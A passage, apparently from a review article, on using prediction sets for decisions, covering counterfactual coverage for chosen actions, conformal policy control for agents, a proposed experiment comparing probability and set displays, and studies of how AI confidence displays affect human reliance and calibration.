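The treatment a doctor chooses can affect whether a patient will be well in a month, but not whether the patient has pneumonia or COVID-19 now. To predict outcomes that depend on the decision, Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each possible action its own set of likely outcomes. The doctor compares the worst outcome in each set and picks the action with the best one.

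Even if each action's sets have 90% coverage, the sets for the actions people choose can have lower coverage. In an invented example, the set for drug A wrongly leaves out a bad outcome for 10% of patients, and the set for drug B does so for a different 10%. A set without the bad outcome looks better, so for each of these patients the doctor picks the drug whose set is wrong. The sets she relies on then miss the true outcome for 20% of patients. With more drugs, the share could be higher.

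Zheng and Jin instead require that the set for the chosen action contain the outcome that follows. Under this condition, they prove that the max-min rule is still the best way to use the sets, and that a cautious decision-maker again loses nothing by relying on well-designed sets. Their method outperformed existing ones in simulations and on data from an email marketing experiment. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a similar problem for automated agents, where using prediction sets to choose how to act removes the usual coverage guarantee.

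### Comparing the displays with people

These proofs concern people who follow the best rule exactly. The labelling experiments described earlier do not show which display helps real people more, because neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities with their sets. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see calibrated probabilities, a set, or the same set with probabilities, and paying them according to a table of scores.

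Paying by score matters because counting correct answers treats all errors alike. Someone with no knowledge of her own would then do best by always choosing the most probable label, and would need no set or other probabilities. With the X-ray scores and equal numbers of clear and close cases, the possible results are these:

| Display and rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, choosing the best average | 8.35 |
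| Single prediction, treating pneumonia | 7.88 |
| Ordinary set, max-min rule | 7.22 |

Supporters of probabilities would have to show that people get most of the possible gain. If participants with probabilities averaged less than 7.22, a set with a simple rule would be better for them, at least on this measure. Supporters of sets would have to show that people follow such a rule and remember the serious conditions outside the set. They should also report how often people reach a score they can accept, since a higher average is not what a cautious person wants. Adding probabilities to a set can't hurt a person who uses them perfectly, but could hurt one who trusts an overconfident classifier. The experiments on road-salting and bus departures do not settle these questions, because participants did not choose among labels.

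One experiment comes close to comparing a set with probabilities to a single prediction. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had participants classify noisy images with an AI's advice. Some saw several highlighted labels with the AI's confidence. The others saw only the most likely label, always in the same shade of green. The displays differ in both the number of labels and the confidence information, so separating the two effects would require another group that sees the same set of labels without the confidence.

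A display can also affect how well people judge later cases. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants estimated the probability that a blood cell was a blast, an immature cell. For the first 100 cells, they learned the true type after each answer. After that, they saw an AI's prediction instead of the true type, either as a probability, such as 86%, or as a bare label. They knew that the AI was right about 94% of the time and could use its predictions to improve their own judgements. Miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration, which suggests that the most accurate probabilities are not always the best to learn from.
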